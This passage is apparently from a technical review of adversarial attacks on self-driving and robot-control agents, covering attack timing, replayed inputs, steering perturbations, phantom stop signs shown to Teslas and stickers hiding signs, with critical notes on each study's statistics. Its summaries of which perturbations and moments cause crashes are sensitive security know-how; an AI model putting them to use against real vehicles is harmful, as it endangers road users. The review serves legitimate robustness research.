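| FNI-RL | 2% | 94% (2.8) | 100% (16.7) | 49% (23.9) |

Against the PPO agent, two or three attacks per drive caused almost as many collisions as attacking every step until the car crashed. The car's average speed and reward imply that drives under the learned attack lasted about 18 steps, so the adversary attacked roughly one step in seven.

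Fan and colleagues also report large gains in "attack efficiency", which is the collision rate multiplied by e^(−0.05 × number of attacks). This measure favours attacks with few steps by definition, so the gains add little information beyond the collision rates.

### What the left-turn result supports

The comparison with constant attack is good evidence that most attacked steps are unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that the choice of steps matters, because the study has no test with the same number of attacks and the same kind of target action at randomly chosen steps. The random attack does not fill this gap, because it altered nearly every step and also chose its targets at random. It often targeted braking just after targeting acceleration, and those contradictory targets could entirely explain its low collision rate.

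The results for different traffic levels fit the idea of critical moments better. Against FNI-RL, the learned attack caused collisions in 96% of drives in heavy traffic but only 64% in light traffic, with slightly more attacks per drive. With fewer cars, there are fewer moments when a wrong acceleration leads to a crash.

A bigger problem for applying the result to video is that the paper does not state how long a step lasts. Judging by the results, a step is very unlikely to be as short as a video frame. In one test, the adversary replaced the agent's action instead of altering its input. With an average of 1.6 such attacks per drive, the PPO agent crashed in all 100 drives. If a step lasted 0.05 seconds, even a switch from the hardest braking to the hardest acceleration would change the car's speed by only 0.76 metres a second per attack. The agent could correct that at the next step, so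 it is hard to see how such a small change could cause a crash every time.

The length of the drive suggests the same. At 0.05 seconds a step, a full 30-step drive would last 1.5 seconds and cover about 20 metres, but Fan and colleagues write that crossing the junction alone takes a few seconds.

SUMO's default step is one second. If the experiments kept that setting, a full drive lasts 30 seconds and one attack lasts as long as 20 frames of video. The 2.5 attacks against the PPO agent would then correspond to about 50 altered frames, which is still only 8% of a 30-second drive but far more than three frames. The agent would also carry out each wrong action for a whole second before it could choose another, whereas software that reads 20 frames a second could correct itself after the first clean frame.

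The agents also read 26 numbers instead of video. An attacker who altered camera images would have to cause the right errors in the numbers for up to six cars at once, including cars behind. Two of the numbers are the car's own speed and direction, which a real car would normally get from sensors other than cameras.

The driving agents also appear to have no memory. Each decision depends on the current 26 numbers, so a false input can affect later decisions only by changing the car's speed and position. The study supports the claim that a few moments determine whether a drive ends in a crash, but it provides no evidence about whether the effect of a false input can persist inside a model.

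The adversary learns when to attack from the agent's inputs and actions, without knowing its internal weights, so the timing fits Fan and colleagues' description of their method as a black-box attack. The perturbations do not, because the study calculates them with PGD and FGSM (a simpler, single-step method), which are both white-box methods that need the agent's network or a good copy of it. The adversary would also need such a copy to know what the agent is about to do before deciding whether to interfere.

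### Tighter budgets and less reliable adversaries

A small attack budget makes the adversary harder to train, because early in training it attacks more or less at random, and with only four attempts per drive it rarely causes a crash to learn from. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, therefore first collected successful attacks by earlier adversaries and trained a set of networks to imitate them. The new adversary starts out close to these imitators and becomes more independent of them as its collision rate rises.

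The study covers the left turn and merging from a slip road. The adversary could make at most four attacks, with ε = 0.05. The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting points. Without an attack, the agents crashed in at most 2% of drives. The table gives average collision rates under attack.

| Agent and task | Adversary without guidance | Adversary with guidance |
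|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 54.7% | 63.7% |
| PPO, merging | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| SAC, left turn | 72.3% | 81.2% |
| SAC, merging | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| TD3, left turn | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| TD3, merging | 65.5% | 56.0% |

Guidance helped in the left turn. In merging, it made almost no difference with two of the agents and was worse than no guidance with the third. This is partly because the imitators provided poor guidance for merging. On their own, they caused collisions in 51% of left turns but only 16% of merges.

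The left-turn result for TD3 shows that a low collision rate in a test that uses an adversary can mean that the adversary was badly trained rather than that the car is safe. With the same agent and the same budget, the guided adversary caused twice as many collisions as the unguided one. The unguided adversary's results also varied by about 23 percentage points between training runs, compared with less than one for the guided adversary. Critical moments occurred in every case, but the unguided adversary often failed to exploit them.

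The size of the perturbation also matters. Wei and colleagues, from the same research group, attacked newly trained left-turn agents at up to five steps per drive.

| Agent | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| SAC | 11% | 57% | 87% | 91% |
| SAC with a safety constraint | 4% | 32% | 51% | 61% |
| FNI-RL | 0% | 56% | 77% | 87% |

PPO was the most vulnerable to the smallest perturbation even though it never crashed without an attack.

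These values of ε are hard to compare with a change in pixel colour. The agent considers other cars within a range of 200 metres. If the software scales distances so that 1 stands for this range, then ε = 0.05 allows an error of 10 metres, or two car lengths, in the distance to each car. That would be a large error for a perception system to make on six cars at once.

### Learned timing with camera images

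An adversary attacking a camera stream has to calculate each perturbation before the next frame arrives. Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022), in *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a network that produces a perturbation from the current image in a single pass, without the repeated adjustments that make other methods slow. Their victim is a vehicle that follows an object by keeping its detected box in the centre of the camera view. They assume that the attacker's software has access to the image stream, where it creates a false box somewhere else in the view.

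One part of the system chooses where to put the false box, and another decides whether to attack. The second part attacks only if the perturbation is likely to work better for the chosen box than for an average one. Yoon and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a small indoor drone.

The switch solves a different timing problem from the one in the left turn. It picks moments when the detector is easy to fool, which may not be moments when a mistake is dangerous. For example, it could pick a harmless stretch of empty road and skip a risky junction. An attacker who can alter only a few frames would need moments that meet both conditions, so there may be fewer usable moments than critical ones.

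Xiong and Chang replay old inputs instead of calculating an image perturbation. In their CARLA tests, the replayed camera image or numerical readings were ten steps old. The adversary learns when to attack and which of the two inputs to replace, and it is rewarded only if a collision follows. Xiong and Chang also shorten the training drives, but let each drive continue for a set number of steps after the last attack so that the adversary is rewarded for delayed crashes.

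The adversary could attack up to 30 times in a drive of at most 50 steps. The table gives collision rates for dense traffic in a small simulated town. DARRL is a training method intended to make driving policies robust.

| Attack | PPO | SAC | DARRL | Language-based policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2% |
| Replay of one random input at random steps | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 0% |
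| Replay of all inputs at random steps | 12.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 2% |
| PGD perturbation with learned timing | 16.8% | 16.8% | 32.2% | 2% |
| Replay with learned timing and choice of input | 35.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% | 62% |

Against PPO, learned replay caused more than twice as many collisions as the next best attack. Against SAC, its lead was only 1.4 percentage points, or three to four drives in 250, which could easily be chance. Against DARRL, it did much worse than the PGD attack. How well a policy resists one kind of false input therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it resists another.

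None of these attacks was sparse. The learned replay averaged 24 to 27 attacks per drive, so it altered about half of the steps or more. A delay of ten steps is also a fifth of the longest drive, so the replayed images are very old for a single manoeuvre.

For PPO, SAC and DARRL, the comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the random attacks differ from the learned one both in when they act and in which input they replay. If old speed readings do more harm than old images, for example, an adversary could gain a lot by always choosing the speed readings. An adversary that learned which input to replay but acted at random steps would have separated the two effects.

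The test on the language-based policy comes closer to isolating the effect of timing, because the learned attack replays only images and doesn't have to learn which input to replay. It averaged 27 attacks per drive and caused collisions in 62% of drives. Replaying all inputs at about 30 random steps caused collisions in 2%. Timing is the most obvious explanation for the gap, but the random attack is also at a disadvantage because inputs replayed together still agree with each other.

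However, the uncertainty figures for this test can't be right as printed. The random replay of one input averaged 30.00 attacks with a limit of 30, so it must have used exactly 30 in every drive, yet the paper gives a variance of 0.31. That variance and the three for the other attacks are almost identical to those for PPO, which suggests a copying error. All the collision rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be if the researchers had run 50 drives per attack instead of 250. Even with 50 drives, 31 crashes against one would be a clear difference, but the result needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figure.

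The three reinforcement-learning policies base each decision on one camera image, the car's speed and its planned route. As in the left turn, once an attack ends, it can affect later decisions only through the car's position and speed.

### Attacks in one short burst

All these adversaries can spread their attacks over the whole drive. Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that this is often unrealistic because the attacker would have to be able to interfere at any moment. They add that methods for finding a few key steps are often very slow to run. Their own attack, SequΛ, can alter only a few consecutive steps.

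Restricting the attack to consecutive steps makes the search for a good moment much easier. An attacker can choose three separate steps from 30 in 4,060 ways, but three in a row in only 28. For 600 frames, or 30 seconds of video at 20 frames a second, the number falls from about 36 million to 598. An attacker can also recognise one dangerous situation more easily than several that have to work together.

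In simulations of moving robots, SequΛ was as effective as attacks on the same number of scattered steps. Krish and Rahmati also found situations in which attacking isolated key moments did not do enough damage. They did not test driving, but a burst suits attacks that use a roadside object. It also suits the left turn, where the car has only one short period to decide whether to brake.

A burst of altered frames would also affect a driving model's memory differently from scattered ones. Suppose the model uses a sliding window of four frames and the attacker alters four. Altered frames that are far apart affect 16 outputs, but each of those outputs still uses three clean frames. Consecutive altered frames affect only seven outputs, but one of them uses only altered frames. A burst is therefore likely to work better against a model that can tolerate a single bad frame, while scattered frames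 may do more harm to a model that one bad frame can mislead. The robot experiments don't show which case applies to driving.

### Brief steering attacks on different designs

An attacker who can reach the steering system doesn't need to alter any video. In *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025) used attacks on steering to compare three designs of driving software: CARLA's built-in autopilot, which is a modular pipeline; an end-to-end agent that receives three successive camera views; and a "feature-fused" agent, a learned policy that receives eight numbers, such as speed and deviation from the planned path, instead of images. An earlier study by the same group, Wu, Zhou and colleagues' *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, covered only modular and end-to-end agents.

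In the 2025 tests, the car drove at 16 metres a second on a motorway and overtook six cars travelling at 6 metres a second. Each simulation step lasted 0.1 seconds. The adversary learned to add an error to the steering command so that the car would hit another car from the side. It observed the traffic through its own camera or, in a version that would be easier to hide, inferred the car's movements from an acceleration sensor.

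Wu and colleagues define a moment as critical when the overtaking car lies within a 120-degree sector to the side of the other car. If the lanes are 3.5 metres apart, the overtaking car travels about 12 metres relative to the other car while in that sector. At a speed difference of 10 metres a second, this takes 1.2 seconds, or 12 steps. The researchers call their attacks "few-shot", but their attack budget limits the size of each steering error, not the number of steps. An attack on one overtaking manoeuvre could therefore last up to 24 frames of video at 20 frames a second.

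The steering command has a simple memory of its own. At each step, the software combines 10% of the new command with 90% of the previous one:

aₜ = 0.1(uₜ + δₜ) + 0.9aₜ₋₁

Here uₜ is the command from the driving software, δₜ is the attacker's error and aₜ is the steering the car carries out. Because of the smoothing, a single attacked step can add only a tenth of the error to the steering. Twelve attacked steps in a row can add 72% of it if the software doesn't steer against it. Smoothing also prolongs the effect after the attack, as the remaining error shrinks by only 10% a step and takes about 0.7 seconds to halve. This is the simple recurrent model with *a* = 0.9, so errors can carry over in the software even without a neural network that has a memory.

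With the largest permitted error, the camera-guided adversary lowered the end-to-end agent's driving reward by 84%, and the car reliably hit the first vehicle it tried to overtake. The adversary with the acceleration sensor was slightly less effective and less consistent. Both attacks weakened sharply when the permitted error fell from 0.75 to 0.25 of the maximum, so there seems to be a size below which the agent can correct the error in time.

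This study comes closer than the left-turn tests to separating the effects of timing and direction. One of its baselines makes random errors during a random 2.5-second period, and another makes them only during critical moments. The learned attack clearly outperformed the baselines. The second baseline already acts at the right time, so its weaker results suggest that the errors also have to push the car in the right direction.

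The modular pipeline corrected small errors well but was highly vulnerable to large ones. The end-to-end agent coped better with large errors but followed its path less precisely when errors were small or there was no attack. The feature-fused agent remained stable up to a certain size of error and then got much worse. A test with a single size of error could therefore rank the three designs in almost any order, depending on the size chosen.

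The ranking also applies only to errors in the steering command. An attacker who alters camera images would have to make the driving software produce those errors, and the designs may differ just as much in how easily that can happen. The autopilot in CARLA, for instance, gets the positions of other cars directly from the simulator, so altered images would have no effect on it.

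## Camera-based simulation with attacks at fixed intervals

Testing how altered images affect driving requires agents that drive from camera images. Sahu and colleagues tested two end-to-end agents of this kind, Transfuser and Interfuser, in CARLA. They altered the images at fixed intervals, so their attacks needed no learned timing.

Both agents use three cameras and a lidar. In *TransFuser*, Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022) trained the Transfuser agent to imitate a rule-based driver. It merges the sensor data and outputs four waypoints, the positions the car should reach next. Controllers convert these into steering, throttle and braking. Interfuser also outputs a map of nearby objects and the state of the traffic light. In *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a safety controller that uses this information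 to limit the car's speed.

Sahu and colleagues altered only the camera images, not the lidar data. They used three kinds of attack. One blurs the image, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another adds coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference, at three levels of severity. The third adds faint patterns that make object detectors report objects that aren't there, with each colour value changed by at most 4 or 8 out of 255. The attacker can't query the driving agent and doesn't aim for any particular mistake.

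Each agent drove one 1,130-metre route in dense traffic, at 20 steps a second. Without an attack, Transfuser's driving score was 100 and Interfuser's was 74.2. The table lists the scores under attack.

| Attack | Transfuser, every step | Transfuser, every 4th | Transfuser, every 11th | Interfuser, every step | Interfuser, every 4th | Interfuser, every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13 | 18 | 36 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |
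| False objects, ε = 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| False objects, ε = 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 42 |
| Distortion, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| Distortion, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42 | 70 |
| Distortion, high | 0.26 | 100 | 21.6 | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |

From these results, Sahu and colleagues conclude that altering the images only twice a second can already make driving hazardous.

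### What happened in the drives

Each violation multiplies the score by a known factor, so the scores indicate which violations occurred. When the attack blurred every 11th step, Transfuser finished the route with a penalty factor of 0.36. This equals 0.6 × 0.6, the penalty for hitting two vehicles, and the paper's supplement lists two collisions and no other violation. For the run with every 4th step blurred, the supplement lists three collisions, and the penalty factor of 0.18 fits hitting two vehicles and a pedestrian (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5).

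When every step was blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck 65% of the way along the route. It also drove outside its lane for 3.2% of the time, and CARLA reduces the score by the same percentage. The published score is only possible if five of the collisions were with vehicles and six were with fixed objects.

A car can also score near zero without hitting anything. Under high distortion at every step, Transfuser covered 0.26% of the route, about three metres, and then stayed blocked until the test ended. It committed no violations, yet its score of 0.26 is close to the 0.13 of a car that kept crashing.

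Without an attack, Interfuser scored 74.2 because the car ran out of time after 74% of the route. It committed no violations, but it drove slowly and made unnecessary stops. Under attack, it finished the route in 16 of 18 drives, and three of these had no violations and scored 100. The attacks may have disrupted some of the unnecessary stops, or the car may have met easier traffic.

This caution comes partly from the safety controller. In a separate test without attacks, Shao and colleagues found that adding the controller improved the average penalty factor from 0.46 to 0.59 but reduced route completion from 96% to 89%. The penalty factor is therefore more useful than the driving score for comparing safety. Interfuser had at least one violation in 15 of its 18 attacked drives.

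Its most common violation was running a red light, which it did in 12 of those drives. This is a plausible effect of an attack on cameras, because lidar can't detect the colour of a traffic light. But the comparison with the unattacked drive is incomplete, since that car never reached the last quarter of the route and any lights there. Transfuser ran red lights in only two of its 18 attacked drives, but it had 51 collisions in total, compared with 13 for Interfuser. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's safety controller for the difference, but they didn't test Interfuser without the controller, so the difference could also come from the network.

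The less frequent attacks hardly affected how well the cars kept to their lanes. With every 4th or 11th step altered, Transfuser's average distance from the lane centre was between 0.13 and 0.38 metres, compared with 0.23 metres without an attack and 1.47 metres under continuous blur. If the less frequent attacks caused the collisions, they probably affected speed and braking more than steering.

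### Why the results are irregular

For blur, each agent's scores rise from left to right across the table, as they should if altering fewer frames does less harm. For the other two kinds of attack, only two of the ten sets of three scores rise or stay level from left to right. Shuffling the scores within each set at random would also produce two on average.

Under high distortion, Transfuser barely moved with every step altered, drove perfectly with every 4th step altered, and hit three vehicles with every 11th step altered. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on what the altered frames show and where the coloured strips fall in the image. They may be right, but chance alone could explain the pattern.

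Each score appears to come from a single drive, because the scores are exact products of penalty factors and route completion, and an average over several drives would rarely be. One collision lowers a perfect score from 100 to 60, and a second lowers it to 36, so a small change in the surrounding traffic could account for the difference between many of the table's entries.

Chitta and colleagues measured how much the scores vary without any attack. They trained Transfuser three times and drove each version three times over the 36 routes of Longest6, the benchmark that Sahu and colleagues took their route from. One version scored 59.5, 44.2 and 44.9 in its three runs. Most of the variation came from randomness in the simulator's traffic, physics and sensor noise.

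Across all three versions, the standard deviation between repeated tests was about 5.4 points. Each score is an average over 36 routes, and averaging 36 independent results divides the standard deviation by six. The score on a single route would therefore have a standard deviation of roughly 32 points, which is larger than the gap between 18 and 36 or between 36 and 60. This is a rough estimate, because scores vary less on easy routes than on hard ones.

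Transfuser's perfect score without an attack was also better than its usual performance. On the whole benchmark, it averaged 47.3 and hit 2.45 vehicles per kilometre, or almost three on a route of this length. A few motorway routes with more than 20 collisions each raise the collision average, so the route in the attack study may be much safer than most. Even so, one drive without an attack isn't enough to tell how often the car would have crashed on this route anyway.

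Combining the six Transfuser drives at each interval gives a somewhat clearer result. The car had 4.7 collisions per kilometre with every step altered, 2.8 with every 4th and 1.6 with every 11th. One would expect this trend if the attacks caused collisions, but it depends heavily on the blur drives. Without them, the rates are 2.9, 2.8 and 1.6. The rate for every 11th step is also lower than Transfuser's average on the whole benchmark without an attack.

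Under continuous blur, both agents left their lanes, hit obstacles and got stuck, which is strong evidence of harm. The evidence that altering two frames a second is dangerous is much weaker. That claim may be correct, but supporting it would require repeated drives on the same route with and without the attack.

### Fixed intervals and critical moments

Attacking every 11th step alters few frames a second but many over a whole drive. The driver that Transfuser learned to imitate normally travels at 4 metres a second. At that speed, the route takes at least 4.7 minutes, so the attack alters more than 500 frames. The learned adversary in the left turn needed two or three attacks per drive, although its steps probably lasted much longer than a video frame.

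Attacks at fixed intervals can hit critical moments only by chance. In the earlier calculation for a car turning left, a single altered frame could use up the last of the safety margin only during a period of about two frames. Attacking every 11th step has an 18% chance of hitting such a period (2 ÷ 11), and attacking every 4th step has a 50% chance. Any period of 11 frames or more will contain at least one altered frame under either schedule, but one may not cause a crash if the car still has some margin left.

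The step at which the attack starts can therefore matter as much as the interval. An attack at every 11th step has 11 possible starting steps, and each alters a different set of frames. Researchers could run the same route several times with each starting step. If some starting steps consistently caused more crashes, timing would be the likely reason. If results varied just as much between runs with the same starting step, the differences between starting steps would be due to chance.

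Tests also need more routes. *CLEAR* (2026), which trains driving agents but doesn't attack them, describes two suitable CARLA benchmarks. The current version of Longest6 has 36 routes of one to two kilometres. Bench2Drive has 220 routes averaging about 150 metres, each built around a different dangerous situation. These short routes would especially suit research on timing because researchers know roughly where the danger arises, so they could place the same number of altered frames before, during and after it.

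Of the 2026 closed-loop driving studies, Xiong and Chang's comes closest to having enough repeats. They ran 50 drives for each of five random seeds, or 250 per attack. But all the drives were in one town in clear weather, and the attacks weren't sparse.

Chance can affect the results even with 250 drives per setting. The PPO policy's collision rate fell from 6.8% to 4.0% when an old input was replayed at random steps, but the replay is unlikely to have made the car safer. Random variation could easily produce this difference of seven crashes. With one drive per setting, as in the table above, an effect of this size would be impossible to detect.

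As of early December 2026, no published driving study appears to have compared attacks at fixed, random and chosen steps over many routes while keeping the number of altered frames equal.

### What Transfuser and Interfuser remember

Neither agent is a good test of whether a neural network's memory prolongs an attack. Transfuser's network uses sensor data from a single time step, a design Chitta and colleagues chose because earlier studies had found that past observations might not improve driving. Its recurrent part only produces the four waypoints one after another, and it starts again from the current sensor data at each time step.

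Once the images are clean again, an attack on Transfuser can persist mainly through the car's position and speed. A false waypoint could also have a small, brief effect on later commands, because the car's PID controllers take into account past errors as well as the present one. A timer makes the car creep forward if it has stood still for 55 seconds. None of this involves a learned memory of earlier images.

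This makes the two collisions under blur at every 11th step harder to attribute to the attack. After each altered frame, Transfuser received ten clean ones over half a second, and its network retained no information from the altered one. One frame of full acceleration adds at most about 0.4 metres a second to the car's speed, which a controller can correct well within that half second. A single blurred frame could cause a crash only if it arrived when the car had almost no margin for error.

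Interfuser's network also works from current sensor data, and Shao and colleagues list the use of temporal information as future work. But its safety controller includes a tracker that records how nearby objects have moved and uses a moving average to predict where they will go next. An altered frame could therefore leave a false movement in the record for some time, though unaltered frames in the same record could reduce its effect.

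The attack study didn't separate these possibilities. A follow-up could give Interfuser's network the altered images but update the tracker with the objects the network would have detected in clean images. If there were fewer crashes, the tracker's record would have contributed to the crashes in the original study.

### How an altered frame affects an agent with recurrent memory

Agents with a recurrent state provide a more direct test, although the most detailed results come from robot control, not driving. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four versions of Dreamer in *ARB4WM*. Dreamer is an agent built around a world model, a network that learns to predict how a situation will develop. During training, Dreamer uses this model to practise actions in imagined situations. The full set of tests has 20 tasks, such as pressing a button with a robot arm or keeping a simulated walker upright.

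Dreamer's memory works somewhat like the Kalman filter described earlier. At each step, the agent predicts its new internal state from its previous state and last action, corrects the prediction using the current image, and chooses an action based on the corrected state. An altered image introduces an error into that state. The next prediction starts from the same state, so part of the error can carry over even if the next image is clean.

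For small perturbations, Zhang and colleagues approximate the total effect on the action at step *t* as

Δuₜ ≈ Σ H × Aₜ × … × Aₖ₊₁ × Bₖ × Eₖ × δₖ

where the sum covers every altered frame *k* up to the present. Reading from the right, δₖ is the change to the image, Eₖ converts it into a change in the image's features, and Bₖ converts that into a change in the memory. Each A carries the change forward by one step, and H converts what remains into a change in the action. The A terms are matrices that play the same role as *a* in the simple recurrent model.

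The formula covers only errors carried forward through memory. Errors can also carry forward through the robot's position and through Dreamer's last action, which feeds into the next prediction. A measured drop in performance includes all three effects.

### Attacks on all, half or a few of the frames

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack schedules on four simulated control tasks, with 20 runs for each setting. They used five attacks, each aimed at a different part of the agent, and random noise for comparison. The attacker had full access to the agent's network.

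They plotted each agent's task score against the strength of the perturbation and measured the area under the curve. A value of 1 means the maximum score at every strength. The curve includes the score with no perturbation, so an agent that failed completely at every other strength would still get about 0.16.

The table gives averages over the five attacks for two of the agents. The last column compares the loss in score under each schedule with the loss when every frame was altered. It uses the score under random noise on every 6th frame (0.96 for R2-Dreamer and 0.95 for Dreamer-InfoNCE) as an estimate of performance without an attack.

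| Attack schedule | Frames altered | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE | Share of the full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 100% | 0.52 | 0.44 | 100% |
| First half of the run | 50% | 0.71 | 0.64 | 56% and 62% |
| Second half of the run | 50% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 40% and 37% |
| Every 2nd frame | 50% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 50% and 51% |
| Every 4th frame | 25% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 6% and 11% |
| Every 6th frame | 17% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 2% and 5% |

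The calculated perturbations did far more damage than noise of the same strength. Noise on every frame left R2-Dreamer's score at 0.91, while the attacks lowered it to 0.52.

Altering every 4th frame had little effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent clean images can partly restore an accurate internal state. They also suggest that the memory doesn't fully recover when the attacker alters every 2nd frame. However, altering every 2nd frame caused almost exactly half the loss from altering every frame, which could also happen if each altered frame had no lasting effect on the memory.

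When the attack altered every 4th frame instead of every 2nd, the agents' losses fell to between an eighth and a fifth of what they had been. In the simple recurrent model, altering half as many frames should only halve the average error, because each altered frame adds the same total error over time. The larger drop suggests that the agents can tolerate small or widely spaced errors and fail only once the errors exceed some limit. The intervals don't transfer to cars, because a robot in these tasks moves differently and has its own control rate.

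### Whether the agents recovered after the attack stopped

An attack on the first half of a run did more harm than one on the second half, even though both altered the same number of frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that remain in the agent's memory after the attack stops.

The robot's physical state could explain the difference just as well. A walker that falls during the first half has to get up again before it can earn more points, even if its memory recovers immediately. An attack on the second half doesn't affect the points earned in the first half and has less time to cause later losses.

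The lasting damage also appears moderate. If every altered frame did the same harm and none of it lasted, an attack on the first half would cause 50% of the full loss, but the actual figures are 56% and 62%. The true effect could be larger if the agents normally earn fewer points at the start of a run, because an early attack could then remove fewer points.

Targeting the agent's memory directly gave the attacker no clear advantage. When the attacker altered the first half of the run, R2-Dreamer scored 0.72 under the attack designed to push its internal state away from the correct value, and 0.68 under an attack designed to make it judge its situation as worse than it was. When the attacker altered every frame, the attack on the internal state was the strongest in only 4 of the 80 combinations of 20 tasks and four agents. All five attacks disturb the memory to some extent, so these results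 don't show that memory is unimportant.

The published scores cover the whole run, including the part under attack, so they can't show how quickly an agent recovered or whether it recovered fully. Measuring recovery would require a separate score for the clean second half. Resetting only the agent's memory at the halfway point would then show how much of the remaining performance loss came from that memory.

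## Tests on real cameras and commercial vehicles

Researchers can feed a simulated agent any image and reset its memory. They usually can't see inside a commercial car's software, so they have to judge an attack by what the car displays or does. The clearest results come from closed roads, where Teslas braked or stopped for images of objects. Most other tests with real equipment cover a single component, such as a camera or a sign display.

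### Stop signs shown for less than half a second

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues studied phantoms, which are projected or displayed images that a driver-assistance system treats as real objects. They tested the Mobileye 630, a camera that drivers can add to an existing car, and a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's driving computer, HW 2.5 and HW 3. According to *MobilBye* (2019), the Pro version of the Mobileye gives visual and audible alerts but doesn't control the car.

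To find out how briefly a phantom can appear and still be detected, the researchers showed the Tesla a stop sign on a screen two metres away for between one twenty-fourth of a second and a full second. The car detected every sign shown for at least 0.42 seconds, which amounts to 120 detections if each test video ran once. It was less reliable at detecting signs shown for less time.

At 20 frames a second, 0.42 seconds is about eight frames. The software may require several detections before it accepts a sign, as trackers do with new objects. That would explain why the signs shown most briefly often failed. The test can't confirm this because it recorded only whether the car detected the sign.

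In two further tests, the car was moving. In the first, a projector cast an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road. The HW 2.5 car approached at 18 miles an hour (8 metres a second) and braked to 14 miles an hour. The pedestrian stayed in view throughout, so this was not a brief attack. In the second, the HW 3 car approached a television that stood in for a digital billboard. A stop sign appeared for half a second in the corner of an advertisement, and the car stopped in the middle of the road. Both tests were demonstrations and do not provide a success rate.

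The project's web page says the billboard sign appeared for 125 milliseconds instead of half a second. Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* reports that phantom images had to appear for 0.42 seconds to fool the Tesla and an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds) to fool the Mobileye. The shorter figure may therefore belong to the Mobileye, which issued false notifications about phantom road signs.

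The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have detected nothing where the phantom pedestrian appeared. Nassi and colleagues think the software probably follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and brakes even if only the camera detects an object. This policy protects real pedestrians when another sensor fails, but it also lets an attacker trigger braking by fooling only the camera.

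These results are for 2020 hardware and software. Carmakers update driving software remotely, so a current Tesla might respond differently to the same images. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), a later version of the attack, the false sign is part of a printed advertisement. Every passing car is exposed to it while the advertisement is up, and the attacker doesn't need to be there. But the attacker can no longer choose when the sign appears, and drivers have more time to notice it.

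### Cars that remember a sign

Hiding a real sign is harder than showing a false one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested sign recognition in four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from top-selling brands in the United States. They put patterned stickers on stop signs and speed-limit signs to keep the cars from detecting them. They generated the patterns by running each of three published attacks on two public detectors, because they had no access to the cars' own.

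Not every car recognises both kinds of sign, so this gave 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. The researchers drove each combination three times. Two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on models for which the attacks weren't designed. For each of the two successful combinations, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

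Wang and colleagues then looked for a reason and found that some of the cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds. These cars kept a stop sign in memory, for example, until they had passed its position.

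This memory clears with distance rather than time, unlike a sliding window, a recurrent state or a tracker. The car saw the sign for one second and still had it stored after a minute without it, which is 1,200 clean frames at 20 frames a second. Trackers typically keep a lost object for three seconds at most.

An attacker who hides a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could store the sign. An attacker who shows a false sign has to succeed only once. Suppose the approach to the sign consists of *m* stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack works in each stretch with probability *x*. If the stretches are independent, the chances of success are

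hiding a sign: xᵐ

showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and gets a false one accepted 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues used this model to re-examine the three hiding attacks. They printed the patterns, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away and ran the detectors the attacks had been designed for.

| Hiding attack | Share of frames in which the detector missed the sign | Estimated success against a car that remembers signs |
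|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The results for FTE show why an average over all frames is misleading. FTE hid the sign in 89% of frames at less than 5 metres and in 75% at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 3% at 15 to 20 metres. A car that keeps detected signs in memory would almost certainly store the sign at 15 to 20 metres. False signs made with SIB had an estimated success rate of 88% on the detector the attack was designed for and 64% on others.

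The exact estimates depend heavily on how long a car needs to store a sign. Wang and colleagues know that one second is enough but don't know the minimum, so they averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to one second. At 30 miles an hour, a 30-metre approach contains about two stretches if storing takes a second and 45 if it takes 0.05 seconds. An attack that works 90% of the time in each stretch would hide the sign 79% of the time with the one-second value and less than 1% of the time with the 0.05-second value. In practice, the stretches also aren't independent, because the sticker and the light stay much the same throughout the approach, and this narrows the gap in success rates between hiding a sign and showing a false one.

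Memory also can't explain most of the pattern in the road tests. The car without a memory detected the sign in all six of its combinations, while the only car that the stickers fooled does remember stop signs. Differences between the detectors in these cars and the public ones probably matter more. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts all sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

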